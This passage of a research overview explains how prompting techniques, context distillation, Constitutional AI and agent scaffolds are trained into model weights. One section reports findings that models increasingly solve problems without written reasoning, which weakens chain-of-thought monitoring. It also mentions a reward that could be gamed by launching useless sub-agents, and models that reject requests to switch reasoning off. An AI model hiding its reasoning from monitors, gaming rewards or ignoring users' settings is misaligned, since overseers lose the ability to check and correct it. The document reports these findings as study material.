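The formula's assumption is only roughly true: the long requested answers on MATH-500 were about 9 points less accurate than chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. The correction had bigger problems on two benchmarks. It did not help on HotpotQA, which the researchers held back as a final test. HotpotQA questions require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and many of the answers are long names, so a reply can pass 16 tokens without any reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added a median of only 0.7 points there. On BIG-Bench Hard,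 the correction helped only when the scoring accepted right answers in the wrong format. Under strict scoring, many short requested answers lost marks for leaving out the answer box, an error unrelated to reasoning.

The choice of baseline also affects which models seem to benefit most. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order of about one pair of models in five. On MATH-500, a model with 10 points more accuracy on its direct answers gained about 0.3 points more from chain-of-thought when the baseline was requested answers, but nearly 11 points more when it was forced answers. The Wharton finding rests on requested answers, as Ariel and colleagues point out. Some of the models that appeared to need the prompt least may therefore have already been reasoning in the baseline.

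Forcing answers is also flawed, because starting a model's reply for it can change how well it answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one model in the panel, almost never showed working when asked not to, yet it scored 50.7% on MATH-500 when the researchers began its reply and 36.2% when they did not.

### What a shrinking gain shows

Asking for reasoning adds little only when the model would otherwise be free to write what it likes. Across the 29 models, the median gain on GSM8K was 50 points compared with asking for only the answer, and 59 points compared with forcing the model to give only the answer. A tool that requires a bare answer, for instance to fill in a database field, may therefore lose a lot of accuracy, even with a model that reasons unprompted when free to do so.

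The gain over requested answers also depends on both a model's habit of reasoning and whether it follows a request for the answer alone. When asked for only the answer, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, gave long answers to fewer than 1% of the GSM8K questions. It gained about 41 points from chain-of-thought over both its requested and its forced answers. Llama-3.1-70B gave long answers to 41% of the questions, and gained 41 points over its requested answers but 61 over its forced ones. The Llama model depends more on written reasoning, but its gain over requested answers is about the same as Mistral's because it often gives a long answer even when asked for the answer alone.

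Responses to prompts that don't mention reasoning steps are better evidence that models have absorbed the technique. GPT-3 tended to answer outright, whereas ChatGPT wrote out its steps on arithmetic and the 29 open models almost always answered GSM8K questions at length. The steps are still useful, as the gains over forced immediate answers show, but users no longer have to ask for them. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models from three leading developers reason by default and reject requests to switch reasoning off.

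None of this shows which training data is responsible. A model could learn to reason without being asked from people's worked solutions, from reasoning that another model generated, from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, or from stored conversations in which users typed "think step by step". Testing the finished model's behaviour cannot tell these causes apart, so researchers have to change the data and train again, as Wang and colleagues did when they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a small model's training text. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on a commercial flagship model. If a prompt no longer helps such a model, that is weak evidence that any particular group of users or tool builders supplied the training data.

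### Reasoning without visible text

The gain over forced answers can also shrink because models are getting better at solving problems without writing any steps. GPT-3 got about 10% of GSM8K right when cued for an immediate answer. Qwen4-Max got 90% right on a sample of 100 questions with forced answers, and chain-of-thought added only 6 points. Some of that improvement may reflect exposure to a public benchmark during training, but recent tests with harder problems suggest the same trend.

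The UK's AI Security Institute tracks how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, because people and programs that oversee AI systems often rely on reading it. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. Both times are estimates, not timings of actual students.

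Models' improvement at reasoning without written steps seems to come largely from a different part of training than their habit of writing steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the improvement to better pretraining, which lowers a base model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity and some changes to the network's design were both associated with better reasoning without chain-of-thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data instead tended to give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base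 model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning.

draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, as an example of a design change that could add to this effect. Such a network runs through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can take more steps without writing them down. Ariel and colleagues' 16-token limit would not remove those steps, so a forced answer from such a model would show only how well it does without written reasoning.

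## Multi-step prompting methods trained into a single answer

Chain-of-thought prompting needs one instruction and one reply, but many tools send the model pages of instructions with every request, or pass the output of one call to the next. Before ChatGPT existed, model developers already had a technique for training the benefit of such extra text into the weights.

### Context distillation

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Anthropic got a language model to behave like a polite, helpful and accurate assistant by putting a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations before the user's text. The prompt worked, but it used computing power and took up space in the model's input that the user's text could have filled.

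Fine-tuning the model on the prompt would not have had the same effect. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but it has no reason to expect 64 at the start of a new text. Askell and colleagues wanted the first kind of effect without the prompt, so they trained a copy of the model to predict, without the prompt, what the original predicted with it. They called this context distillation. The training minimises

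$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large general collection, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the copy in training. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose the charity with the medical literature assistant has a long prompt about reporting trials carefully. The model has written "The trial found fewer relapses", and the next word can only be "at", which leads to a follow-up period, or "overall". With the prompt, the model gives "at" a probability of 0.8 and "overall" 0.2. Without it, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. If training moves the unprompted probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4,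 the divergence falls to about 0.09. It reaches zero when the probabilities are the same with and without the prompt.

The distilled assistant was nearly as good as the prompted one. In larger models, both produced similarly small amounts of toxic text, and people comparing their replies preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to intermediate reasoning. The teacher receives detailed instructions and may write out its working, but the student trains only on the final answer. In one experiment the teacher, a small model that had learned addition from 500 worked examples, got 93% of eight-digit sums right when it wrote out the steps. The student's accuracy without any steps rose from 0% to 95%, and it used an eighth as many tokens. Another experiment distilled the instructions for ten language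 tasks. Without instructions, the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 afterwards, while the teacher scored 43.4 with the instructions in its prompt, so training reproduced about three quarters of the instructions' benefit.

### Four methods, one model

Two years later, researchers at Meta tried this with several popular prompting methods and a much larger model. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, borrow psychologists' names for deliberate thinking (System 2) and automatic thinking (System 1). For them, System 2 covers any method in which a model writes intermediate text before its final answer, including methods that call the model several times. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, was both teacher and student. They tested four methods:

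- Rephrase and Respond asks the model to restate the question in more detail, then to answer the restated version.
- System 2 Attention has the model rewrite the prompt without irrelevant or biased material. As *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes it, the model then answers from the rewritten prompt alone. If a user adds a wrong guess to a question, for example, the rewrite should leave it out.
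- Branch-Solve-Merge is a way to judge which of two replies is better. The model lists criteria suited to the user's request, scores the replies on each one separately, and combines the scores.
- Chain-of-thought asks for step-by-step reasoning, in this case on GSM8K's school maths problems.

The training required questions but no correct answers. Yu and colleagues ran each method on a set of questions, discarded the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the model to go straight from the question to the final answer. They note that suitable questions are easy for developers to get, for example from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. A company that stores its users' questions therefore has material for this kind of training even if no user rates or corrects a reply.

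"Distilling System 2 into System 1" had no correct answers to check against, so it used consistency instead. For Rephrase and Respond, it ran the method eight times on each question and kept the majority answer, discarding questions with no majority. For System 2 Attention, it sampled 20 answers and had the model compose one that reflected the majority. For Branch-Solve-Merge, it judged every pair of replies twice, once in each order, and dropped the pair if the winner changed.

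The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens the model generated in brackets. For Branch-Solve-Merge, accuracy means agreement with human judges.

| Method and test | Direct answer | With the method | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining last letters | 30.0% (27) | 44.5% (42) | 98.0% (26) |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% (62) | 77.2% (112) | 75.7% (50) |
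| System 2 Attention, questions with biased remarks | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, judging replies | 32.0% (4) | 49.1% (2,118) | 58.4% (4) |
| Chain-of-thought, GSM8K | 7.6% (57) | 52.8% (270) | 7.1% (18) |

The distilled judge agreed with people more often than GPT-4, which agreed with them 44.7% of the time when it also gave its verdict directly. Swapping the order of the replies changed the distilled judge's verdict in 12% of cases, compared with 30% for the full method and 57% for the original model.

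A student can beat its teacher because the filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes. On the last-letter task, training without the filter lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 87.5%. But some of the gain did not come from rephrasing. When Yu and colleagues filtered the model's own direct answers in the same way and trained on those, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 69.5%, so practice on consistent answers to a narrow task was enough for more than half the improvement. The coin-flip task is better evidence that the model learned the method itself, because the same control scored 54.5% there, slightly below the model without this training.

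### Why it failed for mathematics

Distilling chain-of-thought worked no better on GSM8K than prompting the original model with eight example questions and their answers, without any reasoning steps. Yu and colleagues observe that GSM8K problems need a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks, but they did not test an explanation.

The most plausible explanation is that the intermediate text serves different purposes in different tasks. Rephrasing a question or removing a user's guess from it helps in much the same way every time, so the model can learn to read "last letters" literally or ignore the guess as a habit. In a maths problem, the intermediate text holds numbers that the next step needs, and these differ for every problem. Without that text, the model has to do most of the calculation before it writes the first token of its answer.

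The lengths of the answers fit this explanation. The distilled model still used about 50 tokens on a coin-flip question, enough for some working, but only 18 on a maths problem. The Branch-Solve-Merge result is harder to explain, because the judge's output fell from over 2,000 tokens to four. Judging may tolerate more error, though, since a rough overall impression can be enough to pick the better of two replies, whereas one wrong step usually ruins a calculation.

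Poor training data was probably not the main cause. Only 57% of the GSM8K answers used for training were correct, even after selection by a vote over ten attempts, but a student model that learned to produce answers of that quality would have scored far above 7%. The training was not especially short either, at 5,000 steps compared with three for the last-letter task.

Despite this failure, models can sometimes be trained to do without written reasoning. Snell and colleagues achieved this for addition, where one procedure works for every problem and a program can generate unlimited practice problems. Yu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which removing the reasoning steps gradually during training worked much better than removing them all at once, though not as well as written reasoning. The underlying model also matters. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the strongest model that Ariel and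 colleagues tested in 2026 could answer most GSM8K questions immediately.

### A scaffold distilled for safety

Anthropic had used the same route in 2022 to make a model less harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with an assistant that they had trained only to be helpful, and which would therefore help with almost anything. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and ran the assistant through a loop:

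1. The assistant answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends a hacking app.
2. A further prompt, based on a principle drawn at random, asks the assistant to identify what is harmful in its reply. It writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another prompt asks for a revision that removes the harmful content. The assistant now advises against the idea and explains why.
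4. The loop repeats with another principle, for four revisions in total.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 requests, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. They then fine-tuned a base model on the requests paired with the revised replies, leaving out the criticism. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary helpful answers to another 135,296 requests.

The resulting model was less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful-only assistant, and still more harmful than a model trained with RL on people's judgements of harm. Bai and colleagues therefore used it as the starting point for a second stage, in which a model compared pairs of replies against the principles and RL then used its choices as the reward. This produced a much less harmful assistant that rarely gave evasive answers. In their earlier training process, they had dropped the initial context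 distillation step because RL improved the model much more, so distilling first made little difference.

For large models, asking for a revision directly worked almost as well as asking for criticism first, and the criticism was often inaccurate or overstated. Bai and colleagues kept the criticism step partly because it made the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The same mechanism could turn the charity's review loop into a general improvement in a commercial model. A developer can use it to train caution as well as capability into a model, with a few pages of instructions instead of tens of thousands of human labels. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which covers how to build documents and instructions into a model's weights, lists safety prompts among the best candidates because they are needed all the time.

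### Learning from the student's own attempts

Yu's team and Bai's both trained the student on text the teacher had written. The weakness of this off-policy approach, according to *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), is that once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a kind of text it never saw in training. Much of the research in 2026 uses on-policy data instead. The student writes an answer without the helpful context, and the teacher, which has the context, gives its own prediction for each next token in that answer.

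Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(q_i \,\|\, p_i)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the student's answer. For token $i$, $q_i$ is the student's distribution over possible next tokens, given the question and what it has written so far, and $p_i$ is the teacher's, given the same text plus the context. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many questions and answers. This objective differs from the 2021 one in that it uses the student's own answer and reverses the order of the two distributions. Suppose the student gives a word a probability of 30% where the teacher gives it 1%. In the new order, that word adds 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.01), or about 1.02, to the loss. In the old order, the word's own term is about −0.03, and the error raises the loss indirectly,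 by leaving less probability for better words. The new order therefore strongly penalizes text the teacher would almost never write.

A small Llama model scored 59.4% on medical exam questions without a prompt written for them and 66.4% with it. The older form of context distillation raised its unprompted score to 71.0%, and the on-policy form raised it to 76.3%. The distilled model can outscore the prompted one because it also trains on questions from the same dataset. On a test of recognising hateful or offensive text, the small Llama model scored about 83% with either form.

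Ye and colleagues also used context that the model had written itself. The model solved maths problems, wrote down general lessons from its solutions, and was then trained to work as if those lessons were in its prompt. Its score on new problems rose from 75.0% to 79.7% without using the problems' correct answers in training, but the researchers chose which version to report by its test score, which inflates the result. On a validation set, giving the model whole old solutions as context cut accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%, while giving it the lessons raised accuracy to 77.4%. Ye and colleagues suggest that a company could collect such lessons from a model used by many people and periodically train them into the weights. That would turn traces into general training data without copying users' text into the training set.

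Researchers have tried many other kinds of context. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026), the teacher sees the question together with its correct answer, while other projects use a user's follow-up message or the harness around an agent. *P^2O* (2026) applies the idea within RL. An added prompt template helps the model solve problems it finds hard, and training then makes those solutions more likely in response to the question without the template. If the template stays in place during training, the model may keep depending on it.

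These methods have only partly overcome the failure with mathematics. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without reasoning at length. The teacher was given its own written reasoning for each problem, while the student was given only the problem. They kept only problems that the teacher had solved correctly, so wrong answers were much less of a concern than in Yu's experiment. On GSM8K the student improved from 86% to about 92%, close to the teacher's 94%. It used almost 290 tokens, an eighth of the teacher's 2,300 but slightly more than it had used before training. The student had learned to make better use of a short written solution but still relied on one.

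On graph colouring, which requires assigning colours so that no two connected points match, the student did give a nearly bare answer of about 70 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 29% to 12%. When the teacher had seen only 30% to 70% of its reasoning, so that the student had to learn to skip just that part, the student beat the teacher's 92% by four or five percentage points and wrote about half to two thirds as much. Training can evidently shorten written reasoning a great deal, but some problems still need some of it.

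On-policy training has its own difficulties. Ye and colleagues found that the teacher has to stay fixed. When they updated it along with the student, the score on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was 18.8% instead of 53.9%. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave distilled models their original context back and found that accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups. The models sometimes failed questions that they had just answered correctly without the context. An extra training term that penalises such changes reduced the damage in 12 of the 14. Until developers routinely do something similar, a tool builder whose prompt has been trained into the underlying model could get worse results by continuing to send it.

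### How far the gains spread

Yu and colleagues tested each distilled model on the kind of task it had trained on. Their widest test was of the judge, which trained on one collection of conversations and was tested on another, covering eight areas from writing to coding. It agreed with human experts 72% of the time, compared with 28% for the original model. The skill carried over to new material, but the task was still judging replies. The experiments don't show whether the model that learned to join last letters became better at anything else.

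Snell and colleagues tested directly whether distilled skills transfer to other tasks. They distilled step-by-step addition into an 11-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on eight-digit sums without written steps rose from 1% to 17%. On simple word problems about adding two numbers, which were not in the distillation data, accuracy rose from 17% to 30%. Performance on a broad set of other language tasks stayed about the same, but only after the researchers mixed about 65,000 general examples into the training to prevent forgetting.

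The newer methods cause less forgetting, but they don't produce wide gains either. After Ye and colleagues distilled lessons about maths or puzzles, scores on an instruction-following test stayed within about half a point of their starting point. Kalwar and colleagues found that training on GSM8K also helped with harder mathematics, but for graph colouring they report only that the model kept its existing ability.

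How far a gain spreads seems to depend mostly on what the context is about and which questions the developer uses. Anthropic's 2021 prompt described a general manner of behaving, and it made models better at handling harmful requests even though none of its 14 conversations contained a refusal. Lessons about a box-pushing puzzle are of little use elsewhere. If a developer used only medical questions to distill a scaffold that extracts follow-up periods from clinical trials, the model would probably improve at little besides reading trials. An instruction to find and fix faults in a draft could affect almost everything the model writes, if the developer ran it on a broad mix of requests.

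Even a narrow improvement in judging can have broad effects, because developers use models to compare replies and filter training data, as Anthropic did in the second stage of Constitutional AI. A judge that needs four tokens per verdict can deliver about 500 verdicts with the output tokens Branch-Solve-Merge uses for one, and those verdicts can steer training in any subject the judge handles well. A builder who publishes a good procedure for checking answers in one field may therefore contribute more to general AI progress than one who publishes a good procedure for writing them.

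## Agent scaffolds turned into trained behaviour

Context distillation and its successors train a model to give a better single answer. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Its scaffold supplies the prompt, runs each tool the model calls, and returns the result. The scaffold may also split the job between several copies of the model, or shorten the record of the work when it grows too long. Since 2022, researchers and companies have trained models to do some of these tasks themselves.

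### Reasoning, acting and observing

The basic agent scaffold is a loop. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave Google's PaLM a few worked examples in which a person alternated between thoughts, actions and observations. Suppose the question is whether a novelist was born before the director who adapted the novel. The model writes that it needs the novelist's date of birth, then writes a search command. The surrounding program runs the search on Wikipedia and adds the first five sentences of the article to the text. The model notes the date, writes that it now needs the director's, and searches again. The run ends when the model writes a command containing its final answer.

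To find out what the thoughts contributed, Yao and colleagues deleted them from the examples and kept the actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best prompt with thoughts succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best one without. The difference was small on HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, where ReAct scored 27.4% with thoughts and 25.7% without. Chain-of-thought, which did no searches, scored 29.4%. Searching did keep the model from inventing facts, which accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures the researchers examined and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, and sometimes repeated the same step until it ran out of turns.

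In the same paper, Yao and colleagues made an early attempt to train the loop into a model's weights. They fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct runs that had reached the correct answer. ReAct had been the worst of the methods tested when these models were only prompted, but it became the best after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on chain-of-thought answers worked much less well. Yao and colleagues think it mainly taught the models to memorise facts, some of them false, whereas the ReAct runs taught them how to look facts up.

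*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) extended this to more models, fine-tuning them on 500 successful HotpotQA runs by GPT-4 with a Google search tool. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 14.8% with prompting to 26.2% after fine-tuning, and GPT-3.5's from 31.4% to 39.2%, not far below GPT-4's 42.0% with the ReAct prompt. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 no longer needed worked examples in its prompt, which cut the time per question from 9.0 seconds to 2.7. When the search tool returned nothing half the time, the fine-tuned model lost about a seventh of its score, compared with a third for the prompted model.

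The method needs enough successful runs. *FireAct* reports that the Llama models could not even learn the format from 200 runs. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) repeated the procedure with ChatGPT in place of GPT-4 and got 162 usable runs from 500 HotpotQA questions, but the model trained on them scored below ordinary ReAct prompting. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, training on 283 runs was enough to beat ReAct prompting.

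It is less clear whether the models learned a general habit of looking things up. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct succeeded in ALFWorld because its worked examples closely resembled the task, rather than because it mixed thoughts with actions. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms could reduce performance. Fine-tuning supplies hundreds of similar examples, so part of FireAct's gain may be familiarity with HotpotQA. The transfer tests are consistent with this explanation. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 beat the prompted version by 44.0% to 40.8% on a question set similar to HotpotQA, but Chen and colleagues found that the training hardly carried over to StrategyQA or to multiple-choice exams.

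### Dividing work among several agents

Multi-agent scaffolds give different jobs to different copies of a model. One copy might plan, another search and a third check the result, with a program passing messages between them. *Chain-of-Agents* (2025), from the phone maker OPPO, describes how to train a single model to perform all these roles in one continuous text. The researchers ran OAgents, an open-source multi-agent system, on a large set of questions and recorded which agent acted at each step, the information it had and what it produced. They rewrote each run as one sequence in which the model switches between roles such as planner, searcher and verifier.

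The researchers discarded runs with wrong answers or fewer than five steps, and gave extra weight to runs in which the system corrected an answer after a checking agent doubted it. This left about 7,600 runs for web research. During fine-tuning, they excluded the tools' output from the training target so that the model learned to issue searches rather than predict the contents of web pages. They then trained the model with RL on 10,427 other questions, rewarding it only when another model judged its final answer correct.

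The main test was 103 text questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that people find fairly easy. The trained model, based on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 50.5% after fine-tuning and 55.3% after RL. OAgents scored 58.3% running on GPT-4.1, a stronger model. The Qwen model scored 6.8% without tools or training, but the paper gives no score for the untrained model inside OAgents, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from having tools. Imitating several agents also did not clearly beat imitating one. WebSailor, which other researchers trained from the same Qwen model to use tools in a simple loop, scored 53.2%, a difference of about two questions. The more definite benefit is that the trained model used 85% fewer tokens than the multi-agent system, although the researchers measured this on only ten tasks.

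The Chinese company Moonshot AI did not copy runs to teach this skill. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name, describes an "orchestrator" with two special tools, one to create a sub-agent with its own instructions and one to assign it a task. Moonshot trained the orchestrator by RL and kept the sub-agents frozen, meaning that their weights did not change. If both had been learning, a wrong answer could have been the fault of a bad plan or a bad search, and the training would have had no good way to tell which. The reward for an attempt was

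$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the final result. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to settle into doing everything itself. The orchestrator could earn that reward by launching sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

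Moonshot also limited each attempt by its critical steps, the number of steps on the longest path through the work:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

In stage $t$, $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by sub-agent $i$. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step launching three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 steps. Splitting the longest job evenly between two sub-agents reduces the count to 16, while adding a helper for one of the short jobs doesn't reduce it. The training questions didn't include instructions to work in parallel, but many were too long to finish within the limit any other way.

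The table shows the resulting scores in per cent. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, WideSearch tasks require gathering large collections of facts, and Moonshot built the third test itself to suit parallel work.

| How Kimi K2.5 worked | BrowseComp | WideSearch | Moonshot's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.6 | 72.7 | 41.6 |
| Single agent, history deleted when too long | 74.9 | – | – |
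| Orchestrator with sub-agents | 78.4 | 79.0 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the orchestrator also reached a given score three to four and a half times faster than the single agent. But these figures compare two ways of running the finished model, so they don't show how well it would have directed sub-agents before the training. On BrowseComp, a crude scaffold rule that discards the history once it passes a set length achieved most of the same gain. Without that rule, Moonshot counted a run as failed if it exceeded the 256,000 tokens the model could process at once. Sub-agents avoid the problem because each starts with an empty history and returns only its result.

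### Summarising a full context window

A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can process at once. A coding agent that reads files and test results for hours will fill it. Scaffolds used to summarise the older steps and paste the summary into a fresh window. According to *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2026), a post on an independent blog, models had not learned to expect such summaries and lost track of very long tasks.

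OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows. When a session nears the window's limit, the model condenses the session so far, keeping details such as design decisions, known bugs and remaining steps, and continues in a new window. It repeats this process, which OpenAI calls compaction, until the task is finished. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours.

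OpenAI did not explain how it trained compaction. One possible method is RL on tasks that span several context windows, with a reward at the end. Summaries that leave out information needed later would then lead to failure more often, and training would make such summaries less likely.

The published scores do not isolate the benefit either. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the new model solved 77.9%, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the score rose from 66.3% to 79.9%. But the new model was also built on a newer reasoning model and ran at a higher effort setting. A test of compaction itself would take two versions of the same model, one trained to write and use summaries and the other relying on the scaffold's summaries, and compare them on tasks too long for a single context window.

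Other developers did not immediately follow OpenAI. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than three months later, and its report describes single-agent tests in which rules in the scaffold determined how much of the history the model kept. On BrowseComp, the scaffold deleted the whole history. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it kept all the model's reasoning but only the latest tool results.

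### Copying runs and practising in the scaffold

FireAct and the first stage of Chain-of-Agents turned recorded scaffold runs into training examples. This method requires access to those runs, and the trained model mostly learns to do what the scaffold already did.

With RL, the scaffold can instead serve as the training environment. The developer needs the scaffold, a supply of tasks and a way to score the results. The model produces its own attempts, so nobody has to copy runs from an existing product, and it can learn strategies that the scaffold's designer never wrote into it. Moonshot trained its orchestrator this way, and Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, in the scaffold of its own product. OpenAI's announcement suggests that it did something similar with Codex-Max, as it mentions training tasks designed to make the model a better collaborator in Codex CLI, the company's command-line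 coding tool.

A developer may be able to train a model in a scaffold without seeing how the scaffold works inside. Some of Moonshot's training environments connect to a model only through a standard interface, of the kind that ordinary tools use to send requests to a model. *Kimi K2.5* describes a gateway between such an environment and the model that records every request and response in the form RL requires. The same arrangement should work for many third-party tools, if the developer can run them and has tasks with checkable results. A builder who publishes an open-source agent scaffold but keeps all user records private therefore stops model developers from copying those records, while still giving them a place to train.

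Ideas for scaffolds, like prompting techniques, can spread without anyone sharing runs or code. Moonshot's report cites two articles Anthropic published on building multi-agent systems, though this doesn't show that the articles changed what Moonshot did.

### How much scaffolds still matter

The choice of scaffold still made a large difference to recent models in 2026, which suggests that training had not absorbed everything scaffolds do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compared public results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. GPT-5 scored 33.9% in Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, and 49.6% in Codex CLI. The gap of nearly 16 points is about three times the improvement from GPT-5.1-Codex to Codex-Max on the same benchmark. These figures come from a leaderboard where different teams submit results with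 different settings, so some of the gap may have other causes.

Model choice seems to matter more overall than scaffold choice. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares combinations of models and scaffolds, cites an earlier analysis in which scores varied more between models than between scaffolds, and a lean scaffold kept its accuracy at lower cost. It also cites a finding from *Harness-Bench* (2026) that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold. Stronger models may be less sensitive because they have learned to do part of the scaffold's work, or because they make fewer mistakes of every kind, which leaves less for any scaffold to catch.

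Training in one scaffold can make a model depend on it. OpenAI recommends its Codex models only for coding tasks in Codex or similar environments. *Harness-Bench* cites a study called AgencyBench, which found that companies' proprietary models perform best in the companies' own agent software. Neither fact proves that changing scaffolds hurts performance, because a company's own scaffold may simply be better. A fair test would run two models, each trained in a different scaffold, in both scaffolds. If each model did best in the scaffold it was trained in, scaffold quality alone could not explain the results.

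*Chain-of-Agents* provides more direct evidence. The OPPO researchers gave their web research model two tools it had never used, with full instructions in the prompt. The model called them at sensible moments, but in the vast majority of cases it got the format slightly wrong, for instance by leaving out the marks required around a piece of code, and the task failed. Another of their models, trained on programming and mathematics, used unfamiliar tools correctly on the first attempt. The researchers attribute this to the strict formatting its training required. Dependence on a particular scaffold may therefore result more from narrow training than from agent training in general.

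Some failures in a new scaffold come from incompatible software rather than from what the model learned. Moonshot tested Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench without its reasoning mode because the benchmark's default scaffold was incompatible with the way the model handled earlier reasoning. New code could fix that without retraining.

### What cannot move into the weights

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, gives a definition that helps to show where absorption stops. A scaffold consists of three procedures. $C$ builds the text that the model processes, $U$ carries out the model's actions, and $T$ decides when to stop. At each step

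$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t; x)$$

where $s_t$ is the current state of the work on task $x$, including files, history and remaining budget. The model's distribution over responses is $\pi$, its chosen action is $a_t$, and $o_t$ is the observation that comes back.

Training can move much of $C$ into the model. Codex-Max writes its own summaries, and Kimi K2.5's orchestrator decides what each sub-agent sees. Training can also move part of $T$ into the model. Even the ReAct prompt let the model declare itself finished, although Yao and colleagues still stopped it after seven steps on HotpotQA. $U$ has to stay outside the model. A model can learn when to search and how to phrase the query, but a program has to fetch today's search results. Training can even add to $U$, since Kimi K2.5's orchestrator needs a program that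 can start sub-agents and run them in parallel.

Permissions should be enforced outside the model. By default, Codex confines an agent's file changes to its workspace and blocks network access unless a developer turns it on. Training could make a model reluctant to change files outside the workspace, but that reluctance can fail under an unusual instruction. The external restriction holds whatever the model writes, unless the software enforcing it has a flaw. Permissions also differ between users of the same model.

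Private data could end up in a model's weights. If a charity's users let its medical assistant search their unpublished trial results, a developer with access to the results could fine-tune a model on them. The model might then reveal them to anyone who used it, and it would need retraining whenever a result changed. Keeping the results in a database lets the charity check who is asking, correct an entry and delete it on request. A model can still learn to read such results carefully by training on other trials.

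## What chat conversations teach a model

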